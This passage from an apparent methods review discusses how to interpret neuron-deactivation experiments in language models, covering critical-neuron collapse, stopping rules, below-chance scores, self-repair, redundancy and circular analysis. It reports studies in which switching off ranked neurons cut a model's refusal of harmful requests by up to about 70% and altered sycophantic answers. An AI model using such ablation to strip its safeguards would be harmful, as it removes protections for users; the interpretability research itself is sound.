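| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million | 710,000 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.9 | 22,100 | 2,800 times |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 | 2,200 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.4 | 807 | 86 times |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 12.4 | 401 | 32 times |
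| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.1 | 1,280 | 21 times |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 | 14 times |

A model that gave every token in its vocabulary equal probability would have a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size, about 128,000 for Llama 3.3. A perplexity of 3.9 million is much worse, which means the damaged model concentrates its probability on the wrong tokens.

Qin and colleagues illustrate the collapse with the question "What is the capital of France?" in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one critical neuron off and 0.46 with two off, when it was still the most likely token. With all three off, the probability was 0.000005, and 30,697 other tokens were more likely. Probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1, which can distort the shape of a curve. The logarithm of the odds has no such limits, and it fell by 1.2 with the second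 neuron and by 12 with the third, so the sudden drop for this question is not caused by the limits on probability.

Most of the neurons in this study differ from those discussed so far. They belong to the matrix that turns a feed-forward layer's activations into its output, and each is apparently one coordinate of the sum h₁v₁ + … + hₘvₘ. Every neuron in the layer contributes to that coordinate, so setting it to zero removes a small part of every neuron's contribution rather than all of one neuron's.

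The collapse comes very early. By contrast, in three models of about 70 billion parameters, perplexity rose only gradually when Qin and colleagues switched off up to 1,000 random neurons or the 1,000 with the largest activations. After the collapse, the same three models scored zero on all seven benchmarks tested, which covered general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, code, factual questions and following instructions. Qin and colleagues conclude that the neurons behind the collapse serve the core processing of language rather than any single task.

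Even that may credit the neurons with too much. Qin and colleagues also multiplied the activations of the seven critical neurons in Llama 3.3 70B by various factors:

| Factor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 5.5 | 6.1 | 2,194 | 3.9 million | 25.8 |

Reversing the sign of the activations did far less harm than setting them to zero. If the model were using information carried by these values, reversing them should have done at least as much harm as zeroing them. The model seems to need large values of either sign to keep later computations in their normal range. Fixing the neurons at their mean activations would test this. Qin and colleagues suggest a connection with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of a model's attention regardless of their meaning.

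### How the stopping rule affects the threshold

Qin and colleagues describe the collapse as a sharp "phase transition" in every model they tested. However, their search always ends with a collapse, because it stops at the first step where perplexity has risen tenfold. If deactivating each neuron raised perplexity by a further 20%, perplexity would reach 8.9 times its original value after 12 neurons and 10.7 times after 13. The search would then return a critical set of 13 neurons, even though each one had the same proportional effect.

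The size of the final increase is more informative. If perplexity rises gradually, it should end only slightly above ten times its starting value. In Llama 3.3 70B it ended at 710,000 times its starting value, so at least one of the last steps must have caused a very large increase. In Qwen2.5-32B it ended at 14 times its starting value, which a gradual rise would explain just as well. In all four models where perplexity rose less than 100-fold, at least 11 neurons had to be deactivated. The comparison is approximate because the search used one short passage and the table uses other text.

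Qin and colleagues repeated the search in three models with other stopping points. In Gemma 7B, turning off the same three neurons was enough whether the required increase was tenfold or 10²⁰-fold. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, three neurons were enough for any increase up to a thousandfold. In Qwen2.5-32B, turning off even 1,000 neurons did not produce a hundredfold increase, so its set of 45 is critical only by the tenfold standard.

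The best evidence for a true threshold comes from two small models, in which Qin and colleagues switched off every possible combination of the four critical neurons. This test doesn't depend on the stopping rule.

| Neurons off | Llama 3.2 1B, highest perplexity | Llama 3.2 3B, highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Any three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
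| All four | 1.6 million | 390,000 |

The search guarantees only that deactivating the first three neurons in the ranking is not enough to cause the collapse. Deactivating some other three, or even the fourth neuron alone, could still have caused it. None of these did, so in these models any one of the four can prevent the collapse if left active. This is a much larger version of the OR pair, and it shows a threshold inside the network rather than in the scoring. It is not known whether the models with 28 or 45 critical neurons also have such a threshold.

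### Scores below chance

Two of the seven benchmarks are multiple-choice. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so a model that had lost all its knowledge of science but could still pick a letter would score about 25% by guessing. The probability of guessing wrong on all 198 questions is about 2 in 10²⁵. A score of zero therefore means the model has stopped giving usable answers.

The damaged models' output confirms this. When asked for the capital of France or the sum of 2 and 2, the two Llama-based models wrote rows of backslashes, and Qwen2.5-72B wrote a jumble of brackets and other characters. On the other multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU-Pro, Qin and colleagues accepted an answer only if it used one exact phrase. On several benchmarks, they also counted incoherent responses as failures.

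The seven zeros are therefore closer to one finding than to seven. For the coding benchmark, Qin and colleagues measured how often they could extract something that looked like code, whether or not it worked. For one mathematics benchmark, they looked for signs of reasoning, such as arithmetic symbols or the word "therefore". A model that writes only backslashes fails all of these tests, however much knowledge it has kept.

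Answer format can affect accuracy even before any neuron is deactivated. The intact DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 18.7% on GPQA Diamond, which is below chance. Qin and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens, and this model usually reasons at length before it answers, so it probably reached the limit before answering many of the questions.

Scores can also fall below chance while the model still gives well-formed answers, if the replacement values steer it towards wrong ones. The contrasting values that Han and colleagues used can do this. With a small test set, a score slightly below chance may be noise.

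#### Accuracy retained above chance

Raw accuracy makes losses hard to compare between tasks, because guessing earns more on some tasks than on others. A better measure is the share of the model's lead over guessing that remains:

R(N) = (A(N) − c) ÷ (A(0) − c),

where A(N) is the accuracy with N neurons off and c is the chance level. R is 1 for the intact model, 0 at chance and negative below it.

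If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 34% on four-option questions, R = (34 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25) = 0.16. Dividing 34 by 80 gives 43%, which overstates how much ability the model has kept because it includes the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, R is 0.69 with four options and 0.50 with two, so the same 20-point loss is more serious on the two-option task.

The formula works only when the intact model scores clearly above chance. Llama 3.3 70B started at 28.8% on GPQA Diamond, so its fall to zero gives R = −25 ÷ 3.8 = −6.6. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which started below chance, a fall to zero gives R = −25 ÷ −6.3 = 4.0, as if the damaged model had kept four times its original ability. When the denominator is this small, the experimenter should choose another task.

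The chance level, c, can be higher than one divided by the number of options. If 60% of the recordings in an emotion test are neutral, a model that answers "neutral" every time scores 60%, so c should be 60%. Damaged models may well settle on a single answer. On a balanced four-option test, a model that always answers "B" and a model that guesses at random both score 25%, but counting how often each option appears distinguishes the two failures.

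#### Checking format and fluency

A simple way to detect format failure is to split the score into two parts:

accuracy = (share of answers that are valid) × (accuracy among valid answers).

In these invented results for four-option questions, two models have the same score for different reasons:

| | Valid answers | Right among valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format failure | 20% | 75% | 15% |
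| Lost knowledge | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Pushed towards wrong answers | 100% | 15% | 15% |

Accuracy among valid answers can overstate a damaged model's ability, since the model may give valid answers mainly to easy questions. The share of valid answers should therefore be plotted as a separate curve alongside accuracy for every N.

Another approach is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the option letters instead of grading its written answer. This always yields an answer, so a format failure cannot reduce the score to zero. But it also hides the failure, since even a model that could write only backslashes would get a score. It works best alongside a fluency test, such as perplexity on ordinary text, and a reading of some full answers at the N where the decline begins.

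### When the score and the behaviour come apart

A model can stay fluent and still get a misleading score. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-2B factual questions that it answered correctly, then asked whether it was sure and suggested a wrong answer. The intact model gave in on 11 of 30 questions (36.7%). With 20 of the roughly 147,000 feed-forward neurons turned off, it gave in on none of them. Because there were only 30 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 10%.

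Deactivating neurons this way made the model firmer about its own answers in this test, but it also made the model more agreeable about users' errors in another. Liu and colleagues tried 200 prompts that stated a common misconception as fact. The intact model corrected 51.5% of them, but with ten neurons off it corrected none. The first test alone makes the 20 neurons look like the cause of sycophancy, and switching them off look like a cure.

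Liu and colleagues propose that this happens because the neurons make the model second-guess a statement when there is a conflict. Second-guessing leads to a correction when the user's claim comes first, and to an apology when the user challenges a right answer. When they doubled the activations of the ten neurons instead, the model corrected 88% of the misconceptions, which is further evidence that the neurons affect this behaviour. If their explanation is right, doubling should also make the model give in more often when challenged.

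A simpler possibility is that a change in the model's opening word produced much of both results. Liu and colleagues chose the neurons partly because their output vectors point towards "No" and away from "Yes". With these neurons off, the model tended to begin with "Yes" in both tests. Beginning that way means standing by its answer when the user asks "Are you sure?", but agreeing with the user's mistake when the user asks "The capital of France is London, right?"

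The full answers support this reading to some extent. When asked about London, the damaged model first agreed that it is the capital of France, then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and that the capital of France is Paris. The model could still state the fact, but it no longer opened with the right answer. Someone who scored only the first word would count this as sycophancy, even though a reader of the whole answer would see a confused correction.

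Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in a test of refusals. A score computed from first-word probabilities fell by more than half, but the behaviour almost never changed.

Scores based on the first word are popular for ranking neurons because they take little compute and change smoothly. For the test itself, the experimenter should score whole answers, at least on a sample. It also helps to include cases in which the opposite response is correct. In a test of sycophancy, for example, the user should sometimes be right and the model wrong, so that a model that never changes its answer cannot get a perfect score.

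### A selective collapse does not reveal a function

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) shows why it can be a mistake to name the deactivated neurons after the target task, even when that task fails early, control tasks survive, deactivating random neurons does little harm, and the answers are fluent.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the Apple I computer's processor, whose workings engineers understand completely. The researchers simulated its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run old video games, and used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as "behaviours". They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

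Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves up to 385 whose loss stopped some games but not others, including some that were necessary for only one game. By the usual reasoning in lesion studies, these would count as transistors specific to that game, such as Donkey Kong or Space Invaders.

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple operations such as adding two binary digits. A game depends on a particular transistor if its program happens to use that transistor's operation while starting up. If another game used the same operation, the transistor would no longer seem specific to Donkey Kong. The lesion result is correct, but it reflects the three programs tested as much as the chip itself.

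The example also shows that a double dissociation does not prove that either part exists for its task. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a double dissociation as a sign of clearly separate functions, which lets researchers break a system into independent pieces. But a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and one that only Space Invaders needs form a perfect double dissociation, and the chip has no separate parts for the two games.

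Neuroscientists were divided about the paper, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Some told Jonas they had thought of the same idea years before. A version of it had appeared in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. The ones that can't display video all have damaged video cards, so she concludes that the card is necessary for video.

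Her conclusion is good but limited. A video card is made for video, so the lesion leads to the right label. A lesion is more likely to mislead when the part is much smaller and more general than the task, as with a transistor and a game. Jonas and Kording accept that damaging a whole graphics chip might show roughly which parts do what, but they don't think knowing where a function is located is the same as understanding how it works.

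One objection to Jonas and Kording is that a processor is a poor model of a brain, which is noisier and more redundant and can reorganise after damage. They also urge caution about the comparison because of these differences, but see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. Researchers can inspect and disable every part of an artificial neural network, as they can with the chip, but no engineer decided what each part of the network should do. Some neurons may have a general function that many behaviours rely on, like an adder, and others may be more specialised, like a video card. For example, the six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an" have a narrow and recognisable effect.

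Another reply is that the games were bad tasks, because each one uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording also agree with this, and write that lesions would have meant more if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. Researchers who study language models can choose such tasks. They can also check whether an effect carries over to new tasks, as Han and colleagues did. The effect of removing a transistor that merely happened to matter for Donkey Kong would be unlikely to carry over.

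*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes a part's causal relevance, which deactivation can establish, from its causal role, which the same result may leave open. In its example from zebra finches, briefly silencing a certain brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. The immediate disruption occurs partly because other regions suddenly lose the signals they normally receive from this one, so it exaggerates what the region itself contributes.

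The paper's remedy is to state what operation the part performs and test the predictions that follow. For example, if Liu and colleagues' neurons make the model second-guess a doubtful claim, switching them off should not affect its answer to a plain question such as "Is seven an even number?", which contains no claim to doubt. If they simply promote the word "No", the model should start getting that question wrong too.

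## Reading a small effect or none

Deactivating the ranked neurons sometimes hardly changes accuracy on the target task, or lowers it only when accuracy on the control tasks falls too. Either result is evidence against the claim that the behaviour depends on these particular neurons, but does not prove that they contribute nothing to it. Other neurons may carry the same information, or later layers may compensate for the loss. The test may also have been too weak to detect a real effect, which is the easiest possibility to check.

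### Too few neurons, opposing neurons or too few questions

Liu and colleagues ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B by their influence on refusing harmful requests and tested them on 200 prompts. A refusal score fell by 1.8% with 10 neurons off, 39.7% with 20 off and 71.3% with 200 off. A test that stopped at 10 neurons would have missed almost all of the effect. A flat curve is convincing evidence of no effect only if it stays flat up to the number of neurons at which the model begins to fail the control tasks.

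The effect can also be small because the set contains both neurons that promote the behaviour and neurons that oppose it, so the effects of deactivating them cancel. Average accuracy doesn't show this, but individual answers may. If accuracy is 70% before and after deactivation, but 20 of 200 answers changed from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, the neurons may well affect the task. Deactivating random sets of the same size shows how many answers would change anyway. Deactivating the neurons with positive scores and those with negative scores separately, and plotting a curve for each group, then removes the cancellation.

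With too few questions, even a large effect can look like noise. When the experimenter asks the same questions before and after, only the answers that change carry information about the effect. If k answers go from right to wrong and none go the other way, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. This is 6.3% for five answers and 3.1% for six. At the usual 5% threshold, at least six answers have to change, which is a drop of 6 percentage points on 100 questions or 12 on 50.

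A result showing little or no effect should come with a confidence interval, so that readers can see how large an effect the data allow. If 10 of 500 answers change from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is about ±1.8 points. With only 50 questions and one change each way, it is about ±5.5 points.

### Redundancy

Neurons outside the chosen set may carry the same signal as those inside it. To test for this, the experimenter uses the selection data to find the outside neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with those of the chosen ones, and switches them off as well. Here are invented results for a model that starts at 80%:

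| Neurons off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 200 chosen | 78% |
| 200 correlated | 77% |
| 200 chosen and 200 correlated | 45% |
| 200 chosen and 200 random | 77% |

Deactivating the two sets separately lowers accuracy by 2 and 3 points, but deactivating them together lowers it by 35, so each set can largely stand in for the other. The last row shows that the joint loss is not simply the result of deactivating 400 neurons. If deactivating the correlated neurons alone had lowered accuracy to 45%, and also deactivating the chosen ones had made no difference, the correlated neurons would be the ones that matter.

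The duplicate information may also be outside the feed-forward neurons. This may explain one of the two non-selective results that Lin and colleagues found in DeSTA2.5-Audio. On the spoken-language task, this model receives a transcript in the language it has to identify. Repeating the test without the transcript would check this explanation.

The transcript cannot explain the other result, for animal sounds, because those clips almost never have one. Unlike the other two models, DeSTA2.5-Audio also uses a Llama language model instead of a Qwen, and its developers left that language model unchanged when they added audio. Either difference might matter, but three models are too few to tell which.

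### Self-repair

Redundant neurons do the same thing whether or not the chosen neurons are on. In self-repair, later parts of the network change their output after the deactivation, which offsets some of the loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a certain athlete plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and compared two measures of the layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the output and let later layers respond.

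For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because later layers also lose an input. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, was one suspected cause, but this model was trained without it.

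Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found some self-repair for many heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes it exceeded the contribution lost by removing the head.

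They estimate that a side effect of normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. Before computing its final scores, a model divides each token's vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division amplifies everything that is left. If L is the score of the right word, D is what the head adds to it, and r is the length before removal divided by the length after, removing the head changes the score by

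(r − 1) · L − r · D.

With L = 20, D = 0.5 and r = 1.02, this is 0.40 − 0.51 = −0.11. A 2% shortening hides almost four-fifths of the loss. In models such as Llama and Qwen, this final step multiplies every word's score by the same factor, so it cannot change which answer scores highest. It therefore distorts scores and probabilities much more than accuracy. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding replacing activations with zeros, which alters the length most, or holding the divisor at its original value.

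They also found later neurons that oppose what an earlier head writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and such a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the input that makes the neuron subtract, so the score falls by only 0.3. On any one word, a few neurons usually accounted for much of this repair, but different prompts involved different neurons. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the words, so an experimenter could not simply add a fixed list of repairing neurons to the set.

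#### Does the network react to damage?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts of a model that compensate for damage during self-repair behave the same way in the intact model. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. They changed these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through no information about truth (λ = 0) to the signal for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). At each step, they measured how much various later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict.

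Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later parts, and for 68 of them the contribution followed a sloping straight line, a + γλ. In 52 cases γ was negative, so the contribution rose steadily as the signal weakened. A part that switched on only after a loss would have given a flat line with a bend. They used a single task and chose the later parts because their outputs favour or oppose words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion with negative slopes may be different for other tasks or parts.

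The distinction affects what a small drop means. Suppose the chosen neurons contribute 10 to a behaviour. In one model a later part always offsets 70% of any change in that contribution, and in another a backup responds only to a loss:

| Chosen neurons' contribution | Total, with a later part that always offsets | Total, with a backup for losses only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (normal) | 10 | 10 |
| 0 (switched off) | 7 | 7 |
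| 20 (doubled) | 13 | 20 |

Switching the neurons off gives the same result in both models, but doubling their activations gives different results. If the later part always offsets changes, the small drop is a fair measure of the neurons' net influence. If a backup responds only to losses, the drop understates what the neurons do in the intact model.

Results from attention heads in GPT-2 small fit gradual compensation better than a sudden switch. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three main heads in the "Mary and John" task lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, increasing gradually as more main heads were removed. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each group separately.

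#### Finding the backups

Freezing later parts of the model can show whether they are compensating. The experimenter switches off the chosen neurons and fixes the suspected backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. If the behaviour gets worse than it did with the neurons switched off alone, the change in the backups' outputs was making up for some of the loss. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze the eight backup heads this way, the correct name's lead fell by a further 0.57.

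Rankings made in the intact model may miss unknown backups, because a fully dormant backup does nothing there and looks the same as an irrelevant part. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore measures the effect of removing each candidate with the main heads on and again with them off, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking from the intact model. Repeating both measurements for hundreds of thousands of neurons would take too much compute, but a gradient-based version did almost as well on the heads, at 0.938.

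Compensation can also change along the curve. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten of Pythia-410M's heads that retrieve earlier text, one at a time. The backup heads responded more and more strongly. Other heads, which normally work against copying, did so less and less, and had almost stopped by the tenth removal. Once that opposition is gone, reducing it can no longer offset further losses, so a curve that self-repair keeps flat at first may become steep later. This is another reason to continue to a larger N.

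### Neurons that reflect a behaviour without causing it

A flat curve may also simply mean that the model does not use these neurons to produce the behaviour, however highly they rank.

Liu and colleagues compared eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B. For each, they ranked the neurons by their signed score and switched off the top 50. Every behaviour had neurons that reacted strongly to the altered prompts, but switching them off lowered the score for only two behaviours, refusal (by 64%) and sycophancy (by 80%). The score did not change for choosing between English and Chinese, recalling facts, reasoning step by step, recognising mathematics, using tools or writing code.

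Liu and colleagues propose that these six behaviours work through attention. In these cases, the high-ranking neurons react to the changed prompt, but their output vectors barely point towards the words that decide the answer. Post-training teaches a model to refuse some requests and contradict some users, against its earlier tendency to go along with them, and they propose that feed-forward neurons come to counteract that tendency.

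The evidence is best for language choice. Switching off as many as 200 neurons never made the model answer an English prompt in Chinese. Adding a vector that points from English words towards Chinese ones to the model's activations at layer 20 made it answer in Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts. The language could therefore be changed at that layer, but not by switching off those neurons. Similar additions had no effect on facts, step-by-step reasoning, mathematics or code, and Liu and colleagues did not try them for tools.

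They also propose a ratio that should predict which behaviours depend on feed-forward neurons. It divides what the last feed-forward layer adds to the behaviour's score by what has accumulated before that layer. The ratio was 0.57 for refusal and for sycophancy but 0.20 for language choice, as they expected. They give no ratio for the other five behaviours. Gemma-3-4B also had a ratio of 0.20 for refusal, yet switching off neurons lowered its refusal score by 39%, so a low ratio does not reliably predict a flat curve.

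A simpler explanation for some of the null results is that N was too small. Fifty neurons are 0.014% of the model's feed-forward neurons. In the tests by Onami and colleagues, which included mathematics, accuracy fell clearly only when more than about 100 neurons were deactivated. Liu and colleagues deactivated 200 neurons in their test of factual recall, and the model lost at most one of 16 answers. With so few questions, the true share of lost answers could still be as high as 30%. In addition, the scores for the eight behaviours measure how an answer begins, so the tests could have missed neurons that help the model calculate, for example.

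#### Testing whether pairs add up

Redundancy could also explain a null result, and one way to look for it is to remove neurons in pairs. If Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the changes in the score when neurons i and j go off separately, and Δᵢⱼ is the change when both go off, then

ε = |Δᵢⱼ − Δᵢ − Δⱼ| ÷ |Δᵢⱼ|

is zero if the effects simply add up. For an OR pair, in which neither neuron matters alone, ε is 1. In the sycophancy test on the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, where two neurons cost one and two corrections separately but five together, it is (5 − 1 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0.4.

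Liu and colleagues tested all 105 pairs among the top 15 neurons in each of four models. Neurons in the same layer should interact little, because switching one off does not alter the input to the other. It can, however, alter the input to neurons in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, ε averaged 0.06 within a layer and 0.26 between layers. In Qwen3-4B, the average was about 0.02.

That low figure cannot rule out redundancy, because Liu and colleagues included only pairs in which at least one neuron had a measurable effect alone, which excludes every pure OR pair. Leaving out pairs with tiny effects was reasonable, since dividing by a number close to zero gives meaningless results. In Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, where single neurons had almost no effect on the score, ε averaged between 0.74 and 1.48, and the researchers treat these values as noise. The test is therefore least informative when the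 curve is flat. Testing pairs also misses redundancy among three or more neurons, so switching off larger correlated groups is a better follow-up.

#### A signal that predicts medical errors

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found a similar gap between prediction and control. They gave four language models about 21,000 medical questions each. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to predict from one layer's activations whether the answer would be wrong, which they counted as a hallucination. The classifiers scored between 0.77 and 0.86, where 0.5 is again chance.

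Choosing the most predictive neurons helped only in sets of fewer than about 50. Once sets reached about 300 neurons, random neurons from the same layer predicted errors just as well. Vankadaru and colleagues then shifted activations up or down instead of switching neurons off. Shifting the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on their measure, and shifting random neurons changed it by 0.008, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger shifts did not make the answers more or less accurate.

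A small effect, or none, could mean that the neurons reflect the risk of an error without causing it. Redundancy could also explain the result. If a few hundred random neurons carry nearly the whole signal, thousands of others carry it too, so changing a small set would have little effect. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and it altered only one layer at a time.

The signal may also have less to do with errors than the scores suggest, because the questions come from four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron-7B, for example, got 74% wrong in one dataset and 5% in another. Predicting its errors from a question's dataset alone would score about 0.77, and the classifier scored 0.80. Activations in almost any few hundred neurons probably differ between datasets, which would help explain why random neurons did so well. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the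 corresponding scores are 0.67 and 0.86, so its activations clearly carry further information about errors.

Some of the 16 comparisons between selected and control interventions also had little chance of detecting an effect. In one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave only 89 wrong answers, and only a fifth of the data was available for the test, which left about 18 wrong answers to correct. Even if the selected intervention turned no right answers wrong and the control changed nothing, the selected intervention would have had to correct about ten of the 18 for the difference to be significant after allowing for 16 comparisons. The null result is more reliable for the two large exam datasets, where wrong answers were common.

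### Follow-up tests

Once there are enough questions and the neurons all push in the same direction, four follow-ups help to separate the remaining explanations. The table shows what one would usually expect from each:

| Explanation | Larger N | Correlated neurons off too | Activations amplified | Values patched in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set too small | Target task fails before controls | Possibly a larger drop | Small effect | Small effect |
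| Redundancy | Drop once the duplicates are off | Larger drop than the sum of the two | Often a stronger behaviour | Behaviour appears |
| Self-repair | Drop once compensation runs out | Little change, unless the backups correlate | Stronger behaviour, unless later parts offset it | Behaviour appears, unless later parts offset it |
| Neurons only reflect the behaviour | Target task fails only with the controls | No larger drop than from the correlated neurons alone | No effect | No effect |

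Amplifying works best on a behaviour the model shows only some of the time, because one already present on every input cannot become more frequent. Liu and colleagues doubled the activations of ten sycophancy neurons in Qwen3-4B, and the share of 200 common misconceptions that the model corrected rose from 49% to 63%. Amplifying the neurons they found for mathematics changed nothing. The factor should stay moderate, since multiplying the sycophancy neurons' activations by five made the answers less coherent.

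To patch values in, the experimenter records the chosen neurons' activations on an input that should produce the behaviour, such as an angry voice, and inserts them while the model processes an input that should not, such as a calm voice. If the model then answers "angry" more often than when the experimenter patches random neurons in the same way, the chosen neurons can influence the answer. Together with a flat deactivation curve, this result suggests redundancy or self-repair. It does not prove that the model normally relies on the neurons, because the inserted values may activate a pathway that natural inputs do not use.

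If patching and amplifying both fail, the experimenter should check that the intervention covered the right tokens and try again with more neurons. If both still fail by the time performance on the control tasks starts to drop, that is good evidence that the model does not use these neurons for the behaviour on the inputs tested.

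## Checking that the neuron set was not fitted to its selection data

A deactivation curve can also mislead in the opposite way. If the experimenter ranks and tests the neurons on the same examples, the curve can show a steep, selective collapse even when those neurons have no general connection with the behaviour.

A language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and an experiment may use only a few hundred examples, so some neurons will match the behaviour by accident. Suppose none of the 350,208 feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-4B is related to sycophancy, and each has an independent 1/2 chance of being active on each prompt. The chance that a given neuron is active on exactly the prompts that produce sycophancy is (1/2)ⁿ for n prompts. The expected number of perfect matches is therefore 350,208 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 342 for 10 prompts, 11 for 15 and 0.3 for 20.

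Ruling out weaker accidental matches takes more prompts. With 200 prompts, the correlation between two unrelated quantities typically differs from zero by about 1/√200 = 0.07. About 70 of the 350,208 neurons would still have a correlation above 0.25 with the behaviour by chance. With 2,000 prompts, we should expect none. Neurons are not independent of one another, so accidental matches tend to come in groups, but this does not change the expected number.

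Such neurons can also produce a collapse. On any one question, switching off a neuron slightly raises or lowers the right answer's lead over the wrong ones. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 0.01 and average zero over all possible questions, so no neuron matters in general. An experimenter measures each neuron's average change on 100 questions and picks the 350 neurons (the top 0.1%) that seem to help most. By luck alone, each will seem to add about 0.0034 to the lead. Switching them all off lowers the average lead on those questions by 350 × 0.0034 ≈ 1.2, but the average loss on new questions is zero.

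| Questions used to choose the 350 neurons | Loss of lead on the same questions | Average loss on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0 |

If most right answers lead by less than 1, the model would fail most of the 100 selection questions. Random sets and control tasks would not expose the error. Switching off 350 random neurons would not change the average lead, and neither would switching off the chosen neurons during an unrelated task, so the result would look exactly like a selective effect.

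This danger is greatest for rankings that use the model's output, such as gradient scores and single removal. If the ranking uses only activations, a neuron that matches the behaviour by chance may not affect the answer. Overfitting then fills the list with irrelevant neurons and flattens the curve, which can hide a real effect.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists call this error circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed how large the error can be by applying a common procedure to random numbers (*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, 2009).

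Kriegeskorte and colleagues started with real brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task the people judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The scanner measured activity in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. The researchers used all the scans to select the voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the task with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They got equivalent results when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

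Splitting the data into odd and even runs did not help, because the voxels had already been chosen using both halves. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected the voxels without the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that finding had been an artefact. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, which meant the effect was real but had been exaggerated.

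Selecting and testing on the same data can also produce a false result when a region has a real function. In one simulation study, 100 voxels were equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under C and D. Voxels were selected by the difference between A and D, and then A was compared with B in the same data. The comparison was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, although true activity did not differ between A and B. Some voxels at the edge of the region had been selected because noise raised their measured activity under A. Similarly, neurons that help a model recognise emotion in general could appear specific to anger if the experimenter selected and tested them on the same angry recordings.

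Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 brain-scanning papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 and could not tell in another 20. The distortion may often be small or affect a minor result, so they did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong. They call circularity "the error that beautifies results" because it makes data look more like the hypothesis, which makes a paper easier to publish. Their warning covers sorting as well as selection, so for a deactivation curve, both the choice of neurons and their order must come from the selection data.

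### Splitting the data

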